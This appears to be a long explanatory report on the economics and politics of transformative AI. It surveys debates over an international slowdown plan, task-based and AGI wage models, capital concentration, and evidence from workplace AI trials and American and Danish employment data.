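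Destroying the new data centres is supposed to prevent this, but Davidson doubts that leaders would go through with it. Nuclear deterrence works when nobody fires, whereas here, once one side had cheated, the other would have to attack, knowing that it would lose its own data centres in return and that much of its economy depended on them. 1a3orn adds that radar can detect a missile launch, but experts might argue for weeks about whether a country had started racing towards superintelligence. Friedman has the opposite worry, that a false alarm could lead one side to strike first. Plan A is safer with this mechanism than without it, as Kokotajlo says, but the mechanism would be risky to rely on for ten years.

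### How much depends on what AI can do

Larsen thinks almost every disagreement with Krier depends on whether AI will become far more intelligent than people, but this overstates the importance of that question. One reader replied that fully expecting superintelligence was part of the reason for being sceptical of Plan A. Krier says his doubts are less about how capable AI becomes than about whether it arrives as a single entity with drives of its own.

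Still, some critics can hardly talk to each other because their expectations about AI capability differ so much. Zvi quotes the journalist Timothy Lee, who finds the scenario so implausible that he is not sure where to start. Lee sees an "epistemic chasm" between people who think superintelligence would be nearly all-powerful and people, like him, who don't. By contrast, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours a shutdown, calls Plan A the best concrete vision of a good future he has seen. But he doubts it would work, because he thinks people and AIs working on alignment together would probably settle on wrong answers. He hopes trying it would scare governments into Plan S.

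More evidence about AI's abilities would do much to settle whether a ten-year delay is worthwhile, whether the economy could double every year and whether most people would need a dividend to live on. It would do less to settle whether China and the United States can keep a promise, or whether officials would abuse the monitoring. More capable AI could make the promise harder to keep, because it gives both countries more reason to fear a race and more to gain from secretly winning one.

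The exchange shows that people can write a plan for a fast transition in enough detail for critics to find specific faults. Some of the criticism has changed the group's advice. Kokotajlo would now regulate at home first, and Larsen says a weaker form of research transparency would be enough. The group also concedes that its proposed tax on AI persuasion needs a better design. The exchange doesn't show that a government could carry out the plan, and the group's own odds suggest that a government probably won't get the chance to.

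Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, does not know whether Lee's or Larsen's view is correct. He suggests that the two camps agree now on a list of alarming events, such as unemployment above 25%, and on being much more open to a slowdown if enough of them happen by a set date. People who expect AI to stay manageable could sign because they think these conditions will never be met. Zvi likes the idea but asks who would make such an agreement and who would honour it, since people have crossed earlier red lines for AI with almost no hesitation.

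## Economic models of who gains from AI

The AI 2040 plan needs its citizens' dividend because few Americans in the story still have paid work by the late 2030s. Economic models can't settle whether that will happen, but they show what would have to be true for wages to stop supporting most people, and who would get the money instead. The answers depend mostly on how much work machines can do and how quickly people can build more of them.

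### How the task-based model works

In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) model the American economy up to 2030. The paper's publisher, the Anthropic Institute, belongs to Anthropic, which sells the kind of automation the paper is about and so has an interest in the results. But Korinek and colleagues publish their equations and an online tool that lets anyone change the assumptions.

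The model splits work into tasks, such as reviewing a contract or taking a patient's history. A firm gives each task to labour or to capital (machines, software and data centres), whichever is cheaper. For illustration, suppose a worker earns $40 for reviewing a contract and AI can do it for $25. When the firm switches to AI, the worker loses $40, the owners of the AI receive $25, and the firm, under pressure from competitors, passes the other $15 on to customers as lower prices.

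If the AI costs $38 instead, the worker still loses $40 but customers save only $2. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call this "so-so" automation. It can make workers worse off as a group, because it displaces them without creating much new wealth.

Tasks also complement one another. Korinek and colleagues set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.5. If AI halves the price of drafting contracts while the price of meeting clients stays the same, a law firm buys about 41% more drafting relative to meetings. Since each draft costs half as much, the firm's spending on drafting falls by about 29% relative to its spending on meetings. The share of spending that goes to tasks people still do therefore rises, which protects wages to some extent.

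New capital takes time to build. When many firms automate at once, they all want more chips and data centres, and those who already own them can charge more. In the model, the stock of capital grows by 3% for every 1% rise in the price of renting it. Allen's explanation of slow wage growth in industrial Britain relied on a similar shortage.

Finally, the model divides workers into two groups. About 62% are in cognitive occupations, which include management, professional, sales and office work. The rest are in jobs that AI does not directly affect, such as construction. Cognitive workers who lose their jobs have to look for work mostly in the other occupations, and that search causes unemployment.

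The gain in productivity is roughly a product of four numbers:

labour share × share of tasks AI affects × share of those tasks actually done with AI × gain per task

In the middle scenario, the total gain is 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or about 3%. The 0.45 is a logarithm, equivalent to AI raising productivity on a task by about 57%. The formula gives the same total whether AI replaces workers or helps them, but who receives the gain depends partly on which of these happens.

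### Three scenarios for 2030

Korinek and colleagues give no probabilities for their three scenarios, which cover most of the range of published predictions.

| At the start of 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all work done with AI | 0% | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Part of that work AI does alone | – | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
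| GDP growth over the past year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour share | 60% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Cognitive wages, compared with no AI | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages, compared with no AI | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the extreme scenario the country gets much richer, but workers as a group gain almost nothing. GDP is 32% higher than it would have been without AI, and the labour share is 45% instead of 60%. Compared with an economy without AI:

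- total wages are 1.32 × 45/60 = 0.99 times as large
- capital income is 1.32 × 55/40 = 1.82 times as large

Total wages rise by 0.5% and capital income by 81%. The average wage of people with jobs rises by 9.7%, but fewer people have jobs.

This calculation assumes that the labour share would have stayed at 60% without AI. The share fell by a little over four points in the four decades after 1980, so it might have kept falling anyway. If it would have fallen to 58% by 2030 without AI, then AI raises total wages by about 2% and capital income by about 73%.

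Although total pay stays level, pay also shifts substantially between workers. Total pay in cognitive occupations, such as managers and analysts, falls by 31%, while total pay in all other occupations, such as electricians and cooks, rises by nearly the amount lost. That result depends on robots not improving quickly, which is largely why Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030. They also assume, optimistically, that an analyst who becomes an electrician immediately earns an electrician's full wage.

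Whether cognitive workers mainly lose pay or jobs depends on how fast their wages adjust. In the extreme scenario, if wages fell freely, their pay would be 42% lower than without AI, but only 2.6% of them would be unemployed. If wages hardly moved, their pay would be slightly higher than without AI, but 24% would be unemployed.

Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9% of GDP would restore cognitive workers' incomes and still leave everyone else more than 20% better off. That is roughly the size of Social Security and Medicare combined, and no country has made transfers that large because of a new technology. Compensation is much harder if AI replaces workers without cutting costs much. In a variant of the model where this happens and capital is slow to grow, GDP rises by only 7.2%, and compensating cognitive workers would take 84% of the gain.

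The model leaves out market power, which matters a great deal for who gains. Its markets are competitive, and compute is not separated from other capital, so no AI company can charge more because it lacks rivals. The model has no equivalent of the outside seller in the bookkeeping example, who could take the whole rent. It also leaves out who owns the capital.

The extreme scenario is also not an upper limit. In the model, AI speeds up research, but this raises labour productivity by well under 1% by 2030 because better research does not lead to better AI. The century of progress in a decade that MacAskill and Moorhouse describe depends on much stronger effects.

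All three scenarios start from the same estimates for mid-2026, when AI affected 14% of tasks and people used it for about a tenth of that work. The scenarios differ little until after 2027. A government that waited to see in the data which scenario it was in would have about two years left before 2030, and the rule-making times discussed earlier would take up most of that.

### What Americans expect

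In August 2026, Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 American adults through the polling company Morning Consult. They asked respondents to predict what AI will be able to do, how much people will use it, how much time it will save, whether it will work alone, and how long a displaced worker will take to find a new job.

The median respondent expected AI to match a skilled professional by 2030 on six of eight listed tasks, which ranged from writing routine emails to making a Nobel-level discovery. Respondents disagreed most about the Nobel-level discovery, which 39% expected AI to make by 2030 and 40% said it never would. The median respondent also thought a displaced worker would need about eight months to find a job in a new occupation, compared with the normal three.

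When Korinek and colleagues put each person's survey answers into the model, the median results were close to the substantial scenario, with GDP 8.6% higher and unemployment at 4.6%. These results are weaker evidence of public opinion than they look, because they use only the 3,259 people who answered all five questions about 2030, and none of them forecast GDP or unemployment. The calculation also uses the substantial scenario's values for everything the survey did not ask about, such as how quickly capital grows, which pulls the results towards that scenario.

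People also expected AI to affect other jobs more than their own. Cognitive workers' median estimate was that AI would be able to do tasks that fill 27% of their own hours by 2030, while their answers about the listed tasks implied 71% for cognitive work in general.

### When there is time to build more machines

Given enough time, people can build as many machines as they want at the usual cost. Owners then can't charge extra for scarcity, so competition passes the productivity gains to workers through higher wages. For the extreme scenario, Korinek and colleagues show how much this matters by changing only how readily capital grows.

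| Extra capital for each 1% rise in its rental price | GDP | Average wage | Net return to capital | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | +21.3% | −9.2% | 10.3% | 41.2% |
| 3% (main estimate) | +32.4% | +9.7% | 8.3% | 45.2% |
| As much as firms want, at the usual price | +43.3% | +30.1% | 6.5% | 49.1% |

The same technology cuts the average wage by 9% or raises it by 30%, depending on the supply of capital, but labour's share of income falls well below 60% in every case. That share can shrink even when wages grow quickly, as long as output grows faster.

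From these figures, owners' total income is about 80% higher in all three cases. When capital grows slowly, much of the increase is rent from charging more for scarce machines. In the last case, owners earn only the usual return, but on 82% more capital, which someone had to pay to build.

### When machines can do nearly everything

Wages rise in the long run in that model because plenty of work remains that only people can do. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) examine what happens when that work runs out. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do every task people can. They describe a race between automation, which takes tasks away from people, and capital accumulation, which makes the remaining human tasks more valuable.

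An invented example shows how the race works. Making a product takes ten kinds of task in equal amounts. There are 100 workers and 500 machines, each of which can do one unit of work a day.

1. Machines can do eight of the tasks. The workers complete 50 units of each of the other two, and 400 machines are enough to keep up with them. Labour is scarce, so wages are high.
2. Machines learn the ninth task. If all 100 workers did the tenth, it would take 900 machines to keep up, but there are only 500. The best arrangement is for 60 workers to do the tenth task and 40 to work alongside the machines. Those 40 are worth no more to an employer than a machine, and they could replace any of the other 60, so everyone's wage falls to what a machine earns.
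3. Wages recover if people build more than 900 machines.
4. If machines learn the tenth task as well, building more machines no longer makes labour scarce.

Wages can therefore collapse before machines can do everything. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) describes Korinek and Suh's simulation of full automation within 20 years, in which wages grow at first and then collapse before the process is complete. If full automation takes five years, the collapse comes sooner. In another simulation, AI automates many tasks at once but a long tail of hard ones remains. Wages fall, then recover once there is enough capital. If automation continues at its historical pace and some tasks are always too complex for machines, wages rise indefinitely.

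These different outcomes depend on whether human work has a maximum complexity. Korinek and Suh point out that the brain's computing power is finite, which suggests that there is a maximum. A society could still choose to reserve some jobs for people, such as judges and priests, and enough of these jobs could keep labour scarce. Korinek and Suh also find that slowing automation could benefit workers considerably, but that the economy would give up a growing share of its potential output.

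*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) is less bleak about wages but bleaker about the labour share. Restrepo, who has sat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council since May 2025, distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing energy or food, which has to expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, such as crafts or hospitality, which does not. In his model, AI eventually takes over all the bottleneck work, though people may continue to do some of it too.

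People can still earn a wage in this economy because the compute needed to replace them costs money. If copying a person's work takes $60,000 of compute a year, an employer will pay the person up to $60,000 a year. Restrepo finds that average wages end up higher than before AGI but stop growing with the economy. If 100 such workers earn $6 million in total, their share of output falls from 60% to 0.6% as the economy grows from $10 million to $1 billion.

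Fortune (2026) summarised Restrepo as arguing that most people's jobs are not important enough to automate. In the model, those jobs remain, but their wages stay below the cost of automating them.

Restrepo's result assumes that AI can do any work at a finite cost and that compute grows without limit. The second condition may take a long time to matter. Restrepo puts the world's computing capacity at about 10^21 operations a second, and a human brain's at between 10^15 and 10^18. By those figures, capacity would have to grow by a factor of 8,000 to 8 million just to match eight billion brains.

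### Who would own the machines

A falling labour share matters more when few people own capital. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) revisit the economist Thomas Piketty's claim that wealth tends to concentrate because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think Piketty was wrong about the past, because when owners accumulated capital such as hammers, there were a limited number of workers to use them. Each extra hammer was worth less, so returns fell and wages rose. If robots can use the hammers, accumulating more of them no longer lowers returns and raises wages in this way.

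Trammell and Patel measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same and 1 when one person has everything. In the United States, it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth. If all income came from capital, the income Gini would rise to at least about 0.75, the current figure for wealth. The highest income Gini on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

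Differences in returns could then widen the gap for generations. If two fortunes start equal and one grows at 10% a year while the other grows at 8%, the first will be 2.5 times as large as the second after 50 years. Access to the best investments is already unequal, since private companies held 19% of American corporate capital by 2025, up from 8% in 2000, and most people can't buy shares in them. Poorer countries would also lose their main way of catching up, which is to import machines that make their cheap labour more productive.

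Trammell and Patel conclude that, without a global tax on capital, nearly everything would eventually belong to whoever was richest at the time of the transition, or to their heirs. This is the strongest form of the second claim about an unplanned transition. It depends on machines replacing labour almost completely, the rich continuing to save, and no other factor, such as land, limiting growth for a long time.

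In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) accepts that capital's share may well rise but disputes the inference that it will reach 100%. It could stop at 60% or 70%, and workers would still matter. For capital to outgrow wages without limit, its return must always exceed what savers demand for waiting plus what machines lose in value each year. Fast progress increases that loss because better machines come out sooner. If savers want 4% and a chip loses 40% of its value in a year, the chip has to earn 44%. Albrecht reports that Séb Krier, the critic of Plan A, reaches much the same conclusion.

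Albrecht is right that the labour share could settle somewhere between today's level and zero. The point about obsolete chips is less decisive, because returns would easily exceed 44% if robots could copy themselves fast enough to double in number every year. Albrecht also says that labour becomes worthless if machines are a perfect substitute for it, whereas in Restrepo's model workers still earn what it would cost to replace them. Zvi complains in *Dos Capital* that people in these debates often leave their key assumptions unstated, and the assumption that separates Albrecht from Restrepo here is easy to miss.

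Another objection is that people will always want some things from other people, such as live music. Trammell takes this seriously in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), and shows that even a mild preference could keep the labour share high. Suppose a person's satisfaction from K units of machine-made goods and L units of human-made goods is

10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

In one example, machine-made goods can provide up to 10 points of satisfaction and human-made goods only 1, and each extra unit of either adds less than the one before. If the quantity of human-made goods (L) stays at 1 and prices reflect what the last unit of each good adds, human work receives 9% of spending when the quantity of machine-made goods (K) is 1, 52% when K is 5 and 99% when K is 10. At that point people have so many machine-made goods that another one is worth almost nothing to them,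 so they spend nearly all their money on human-made goods such as concerts.

Trammell still expects the labour share to fall towards zero, because other things could stay scarce too. Spending could go instead to land and patented goods, or to weapons and lawyers, since each side wants more of these than its opponent however much both already have. Time is also limited, and people at a concert give up time they could spend on machine-made entertainment, which may be far better. The American arts, entertainment and recreation sector now accounts for 1.1% of GDP, so it would have to grow enormously to support most workers. These arguments make a high labour share look unlikely but don't rule it out, since they depend on what very rich people in the future will want.

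### Whether people who aren't needed lose their influence

Redistribution could solve most of these problems, but Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) that voters might no longer be able to get it. They compare AI to oil. A government funded by oil has less reason to educate its people or listen to them, because it doesn't depend on their taxes. If most revenue came from AI, governments and companies everywhere could have the same incentives.

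Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue more broadly in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people to take part. As AI takes over people's roles, people could gradually lose influence without any AI seizing power.

*The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes a catastrophic outcome that Carvalho considers unlikely. Owners of capital have always needed workers, and armies have needed soldiers. If AI and robots ended that dependence, elites would have a reason to undo reforms such as public education and no reason to support a basic income.

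Restrepo's model helps show why good wages might not prevent this. A worker who earns $60,000 may live comfortably, but if the compute to replace them costs the same amount, their employer can buy it when they strike and lose nothing.

People can have influence without being economically necessary. Pensioners don't work, yet they are among the most powerful groups of voters in many democracies. Oil doesn't always weaken democracy. Norway saves much of its oil income in a public fund. It had strong democratic institutions before it found oil, which mattered because Norwegians already had the power to decide what happened to the money.

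Trammell and Patel think redistribution could even get easier, since a government would no longer need to let people keep high incomes to encourage hard work. They also suggest that people could keep real power through their ability to cause damage, which may spread as AI makes weapons easier to build. This is a weak basis for democracy, because wider access to weapons would make everyone less safe and, as they acknowledge, a robotic army could help a ruling elite put down a revolt.

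The best evidence that workers can protect themselves is about the period before they become replaceable. In *The AI Takeoff Political Economy*, Leicht describes how the American longshoremen's union stopped a push to automate the ports, even though China already had automated ones. Leicht expects similar resistance from white-collar workers, who are richer, more numerous and more visible than dockworkers. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, workers still receive 45% of national income in 2030, and employers badly need manual workers.

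The longshoremen had that leverage because the ports still needed them. A union that waits until the machines are running has much less leverage, so workers who want a share of the gains from AI would do better to negotiate early.

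## What experiments and employment data show about workers

How well workers can bargain depends on whether AI makes them more useful to an employer or easier to do without. Researchers can test whether AI makes workers more useful by giving some of them an AI assistant and comparing them with others who don't have one. They mostly have to rely on payroll and tax records to find out whether employers are doing without workers, and those records also reflect interest rates, the pandemic and other changes since 2020. New workers do well in most of the experiments and badly in much of the American employment data.

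### Trials of AI assistants

In the best-known study, Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed more than 5,000 customer-support agents who helped small businesses with technical problems. The employer introduced an AI assistant in stages, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with agents who did not yet have it. The assistant was trained on past conversations, including those of the best agents, and suggested what to ask and how to explain the answer.

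Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems an hour on average. *AI Lets Novices Catch Up While the Biggest Gains Flow to Capital* (Leigh, 2026) reports a gain of about 30% for less experienced and less skilled agents. With the assistant, agents with two months' experience did about as well as unassisted agents with more than six months' experience.

A later trial at the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba, reported in *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026), found much smaller gains. For four weeks in early 2024, Alibaba gave an AI assistant to 2,895 agents, chosen at random from 5,940 support agents with less than a year in the job. Their chats became 1.1% shorter and their customer ratings rose by 1.2%, but just as many customers came back with the same problem within three days. The assistant helped only with the opening part of a chat, and agents used its suggestions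 in only about a fifth of their chats.

Weaker agents again gained the most, but the best fifth of agents did worse. Their ratings fell, and more of their customers contacted support again. Alibaba's agents handle several chats at once, and Ni and colleagues think the assistant disrupted how the best agents switched between chats.

People who work in the same job usually have similar educations, so workplace trials reveal little about whether AI helps less educated people catch up. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) reports an online experiment with 1,174 Argentine adults aged 25 to 45. Each received an email from a fictional boss and several sources of information about a business problem, and had to write a reply that diagnosed the problem and proposed a solution. Some participants, chosen at random, could use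 an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

Without AI, the more educated group scored 0.55 standard deviations higher than the less educated group. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person in the more educated group beat about 71% of the less educated group. With AI, both groups did much better and the gap shrank to 0.14 standard deviations, about a quarter of its original size.

Everyone then answered more questions about the same problem without AI. Less educated people who had used the assistant did slightly better than those who hadn't, so they had not left all the thinking to it. But part of the education gap came back. People who relied heavily on the assistant did well on the main task regardless of effort, but only those who also made an effort did much better on the follow-up questions. An employer who cares only about the main task might wonder how much the person was adding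 to the assistant's work.

In Kenya, AI advice seems to have hurt weaker businesses. For *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) recruited 640 entrepreneurs, whose businesses included farms, restaurants, clothing shops and internet cafés (Columbia Business School). For five months, a randomly chosen group could ask a GPT-4 business adviser for help over WhatsApp, while the others received a standard business guide.

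The adviser had no measurable effect on average revenue or profit. According to the published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, businesses that started out weak did nearly 10% worse with AI, while strong ones may have done over 15% better. The owners asked similar questions and got similar advice, but acted on different parts of it. In *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* (2026), Otis and colleagues argue that weaker owners followed generic or misleading advice because they lacked the judgement to filter it out.

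Cruces and colleagues summarise several other experiments, most of which favour people who start out behind.

| People | Average effect of AI | Who gained most |
|---|---|---|
| 444 professionals | Better work in less time | Weaker performers |
| 758 management consultants | 12% more tasks, done 25% faster | Weaker performers |
| 4,867 software developers | 26% more tasks | Less experienced developers |
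| 5,172 customer-support agents | 15% more problems resolved an hour | Novices |
| 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs | None measurable | Stronger businesses |

Exceptions occur even within one occupation. A study of more than 160,000 software developers, based on their work records rather than an experiment, found that experienced developers got most of the gains.

AI probably helps novices most when it has a good answer and they only need to pass it on. A support agent's problem has usually come up before, and the Argentine participants had all the information they needed in front of them. A Kenyan shopkeeper, by contrast, had to decide whether general advice suited a particular shop. All of these trials used models far behind today's. Newer models may give bad advice less often, which would help weaker users most. The trials also tested AI as an assistant, so they provide little evidence about what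 happens when a firm gives AI the whole job.

### Why higher output need not raise pay

Participants in the Argentine experiment could earn up to about $18. For fairness, Cruces and colleagues ranked people only against others with the same level of education and the same access to AI. The top third of each group got the full amount, the middle third got half and the bottom third got nothing. People with AI therefore earned the same on average as people without it, even though they did far better work.

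Something similar can happen in a job market when every applicant has the same AI. Employers will compete to hire more productive workers only if they have enough work for them. As with radiologists, a firm whose support agents work faster needs fewer of them unless demand grows, for example because cheaper support lets the firm serve more customers. If demand does not grow, there will be downward pressure on pay.

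The effect on workers also depends on which tasks AI takes over. The economists David Autor and Neil Thompson point out that if AI does the easy parts of a job, the remaining work needs more expertise, so the job may pay better even if fewer people have it. If AI does the expert parts, more people can do the job and pay may fall.

The customer-support assistant seems closer to the second case. Veteran agents used to have knowledge that novices lacked, and they took it with them if they left. Once the firm has put some of that knowledge into an assistant, a veteran who asks for a raise is easier to replace. The pay gap could then narrow because veterans earn less, without novices earning more.

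### Young workers on American payrolls

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) use records from the payroll company ADP that cover 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month. They sort occupations into five groups by *exposure*, an estimate of how much of the work a language model could do or speed up. They compare how employment in each group has changed since November 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

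Between 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups. This shortfall was 15% a year earlier. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the most exposed group still grew by about 4%.

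Firms made this change by hiring fewer young people rather than laying more of them off. Base pay hardly changed, though the records leave out bonuses and stock.

Records of how people use AI provide some of the best evidence that it is responsible for the fall in young people's employment. Anthropic classifies conversations with its Claude models by whether users hand over a task or work on it with the model. Young people's employment fell in occupations where users mostly hand tasks over, but not in those where they mostly work with the model. The fall was also steepest in the states where workers use Claude most.

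Brynjolfsson and colleagues also test other explanations by comparing occupations that are alike in some other respect.

| Factor they adjust for | Change in young people's employment, most exposed fifth of occupations against least exposed |
|---|---|
| None | −18 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 points |
| Remote work | −15 points |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9 points |
| All three | −8 points, and possibly zero |

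Adjusting for education makes the most difference, but the reason is unclear. Something other than AI may have hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. Or AI may be especially good at what colleges teach, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect.

Researchers also disagree about the role of remote work. Using online professional profiles and job postings, Lambert and Schindler (2026) find that remote work accounts for much of the apparent link between AI and junior hiring. As Leigh explains, working from home makes new staff harder to train and supervise. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not reproduce Lambert and Schindler's finding in the payroll data.

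The pandemic explains some of the earlier decline, because jobs exposed to AI did unusually well in 2020 and then lost that advantage. By November 2022 they were back to roughly their 2018–19 position, but young people's employment in them has kept falling behind since.

A bigger doubt is whether ADP's clients are typical. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers grew by 13 points in ADP's records but only two points in a large Census Bureau survey, too little to distinguish from zero. The two sources match closely for professional, information and financial services, where the gap grew by more than 20 points. They differ mainly in education, health and public administration, partly because the Census Bureau changed how it weights the survey. The hiring slowdown therefore looks real in office industries, but the 19% figure is probably too high for the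 whole economy.

### Danish workplaces that adopted AI

An exposure score estimates what AI could do in a job, but the employer may not use AI at all. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, measured actual use. They surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations, including accountants, journalists and software developers. They linked the answers to official records of pay and hours up to December 2024, and compared workers who had started using chatbots with similar workers who had not.

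The average effect on pay and hours was close to zero, and the estimates rule out effects larger than 2%. According to a summary of *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, 98% of users said that chatbots had not affected their earnings.

An average effect of zero may partly reflect how little time people saved. An earlier version of the study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), put the average time saving at 3%. If half of that had reached workers as higher pay, their earnings would have risen by 1.5%, an increase too small for the estimates to rule out. Humlum and Vestergaard also found no effect among daily users or people who reported large productivity gains, which is more telling than the average.

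Young people's employment in occupations exposed to AI fell in Denmark too, but workplaces that encouraged chatbot use did not reduce their employment of young workers more than other workplaces. This is the best evidence against the view that AI caused the decline, because a firm should have to adopt AI before it can replace junior staff with it.

A comparison between workplaces can still miss some effects of AI. A firm without AI might stop hiring juniors because it expects to adopt AI soon, or because it is losing customers to rivals that already use it. About 40% of workers used chatbots even where the employer did nothing to promote them, so the comparison workplaces were also exposed to AI. The records end in December 2024, and AI models have become far more capable since then.

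Collective bargaining may also make Danish wages less responsive to AI than American wages. Makridis and Johnston, economists who study AI's effects on American industries, point out that it covers about 82% of Danish workers but only about 12% of Americans. Humlum and Vestergaard reply that most workers in the occupations they studied negotiate their pay every year, and that they found no effect even where pay is most flexible.

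Danish chatbot users were more likely than other workers to have changed occupation, often to IT support or office work, and earnings grew 12 percentage points faster for those who switched than for other workers. This fits the experiments, in which AI helped people do work they had little training for. But people who change occupation may be unusually ambitious, and too few switched to raise the average.

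Leigh, an economist and Australian politician, cites a government report that found entry-level employment in Australia has mostly held up. This is evidence against a collapse in entry-level jobs, but AI could still be eliminating some if something else is creating others at the same time.

### The missing white-collar jobs

In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and the group RAISE US estimated that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have had if the growth of 2005–19 had continued. There would now be about 33.4 million such jobs, but there are about 31.9 million (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*).

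White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. If the earlier trend had continued, white-collar employment would have grown by 800,000 instead, so about 1.5 million jobs are missing. According to the report, they are missing because firms are not hiring people in the first place, which is also the pattern in the ADP records.

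The 1.5 million figure is weak evidence about AI because it includes the effect of everything that has moved employment away from its earlier trend. The report mentions higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom. Its comparison between industries is more useful. In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of job postings was 3% to 8% lower than usual in industries that use AI widely, but it hardly changed across the economy as a whole.

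Makridis and Johnston reach a more positive conclusion about jobs. They use records that cover over 95% of American employers from 2017 to 2024, including firms that opened or closed. They compare industries within each state by how exposed their mix of occupations was to AI before the pandemic. Where exposure was one standard deviation higher, output was about 10% higher by 2024, employment 3.9% higher and total pay 4.8% higher. Employment grew where AI helps people do their work. Where AI can work alone, employment did not change significantly and total pay fell slightly.

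This is compatible with a fall in junior hiring, since an industry can grow while some occupations within it shrink. The larger problem is that the gains began in 2021, before ChatGPT. Makridis and Johnston attribute them to earlier tools such as GitHub Copilot, which helps programmers write code, but Copilot was still in a limited preview that year. Exposed occupations also did well in the pandemic for reasons that had little to do with AI, which may explain part of the growth.

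### How much of the gain reaches workers

Makridis and Johnston estimate that workers receive about 29 cents of each extra dollar that AI produces. They assume pay starts at 60% of output. For every $100 of output, AI adds $10, and the $60 in pay rises by 4.8%, or $2.88. On their own figures, the labour share therefore falls from 60% to about 57%, although they put the fall at five percentage points.

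The measured labour share is already much lower than 60%. Roytburg (*‘I don’t think there’s a floor’*, 2026) reports that it fell to 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, does not think AI caused the fall. He says the productivity gains behind the fall largely predate the AI boom and came from older automation, capital spending and post-pandemic cutbacks in hiring.

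The long decline supports Daco's view. Axios' *The AI boom belongs to capital, not workers* reports that employees' pay and benefits, another measure of workers' share, fell from 58% of gross domestic income in 1980 to 51.4% in the third quarter. Industrial robots, weaker unions and foreign outsourcing were all reducing that share long before AI chatbots came into use. AI may have added to the recent fall, but the national figure cannot show by how much.

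These figures are lower than the 60% that economists often use in models because the two measure different things. Suppose a country's income is $100. Employees receive $51, the self-employed receive $8, $7 goes to taxes on sales and production, and the other $34 goes to profits, rent and replacing worn-out equipment.

- Employees' pay alone is 51% of income.
- If $6 of what the self-employed earn is really payment for their work, the labour share is 57%.
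- If the total leaves out the $7 of taxes, the labour share is 61%.

The 52.8% series counts the work of the self-employed but covers only nonfarm businesses. Leaving out government, where pay makes up most of measured output, lowers the figure.

In Korinek and colleagues' substantial scenario, the labour share falls from 60% to 56.1% by 2030. Testing a forecast like this requires measuring how far a single series falls, so we cannot conclude that the economy has already passed that scenario.

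### Why novices can gain in trials and lose in the job market

The experiments and the employment data both show that it matters whether AI assists workers or replaces them. The agents, developers and consultants in the trials used AI as an assistant, and most of them did better. In the American data, employment held up in occupations where people use AI as an assistant, but fell among young workers in occupations where people hand tasks over to it.

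Experiments and employment data differ on how much AI helps workers. Customer support agents and developers in the trials got 15% to 26% more done, while Danish workers saved about 3% of their time. Researchers usually run trials on tasks that suit AI, and most jobs include much other work. Danish users mostly spent the time they saved on other tasks, which may help employers but is hard to see in workers' pay.

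The findings also conflict on education. Less educated people gained more from AI in the Argentine experiment, but Makridis and Johnston find that in American jobs exposed to AI, pay rose by 1.4% for graduates and 0.46% for non-graduates. AI may help someone without a degree do a graduate's work, but they still have to persuade an employer to hire them for it.

The experiments and the employment data conflict most over novices. Novices gained most in the customer-support study, but American firms are hiring fewer of them, and customer service is one of the occupations where Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that young people's employment has fallen. Both findings can be true. If novices resolve 30% more problems an hour and the number of problems stays the same, a firm needs 23% fewer hours of novice work. A trial measures the productivity gain among novices who already have jobs but leaves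 out the people the firm would otherwise have hired.

A firm that saves money by not training new people will eventually have fewer experts for its staff, or its AI, to learn from. The customer-support assistant, for example, learned from experienced agents, who were once novices themselves. But rivals may hire away the novices a firm pays to train, so each firm has a reason to leave the training to others.

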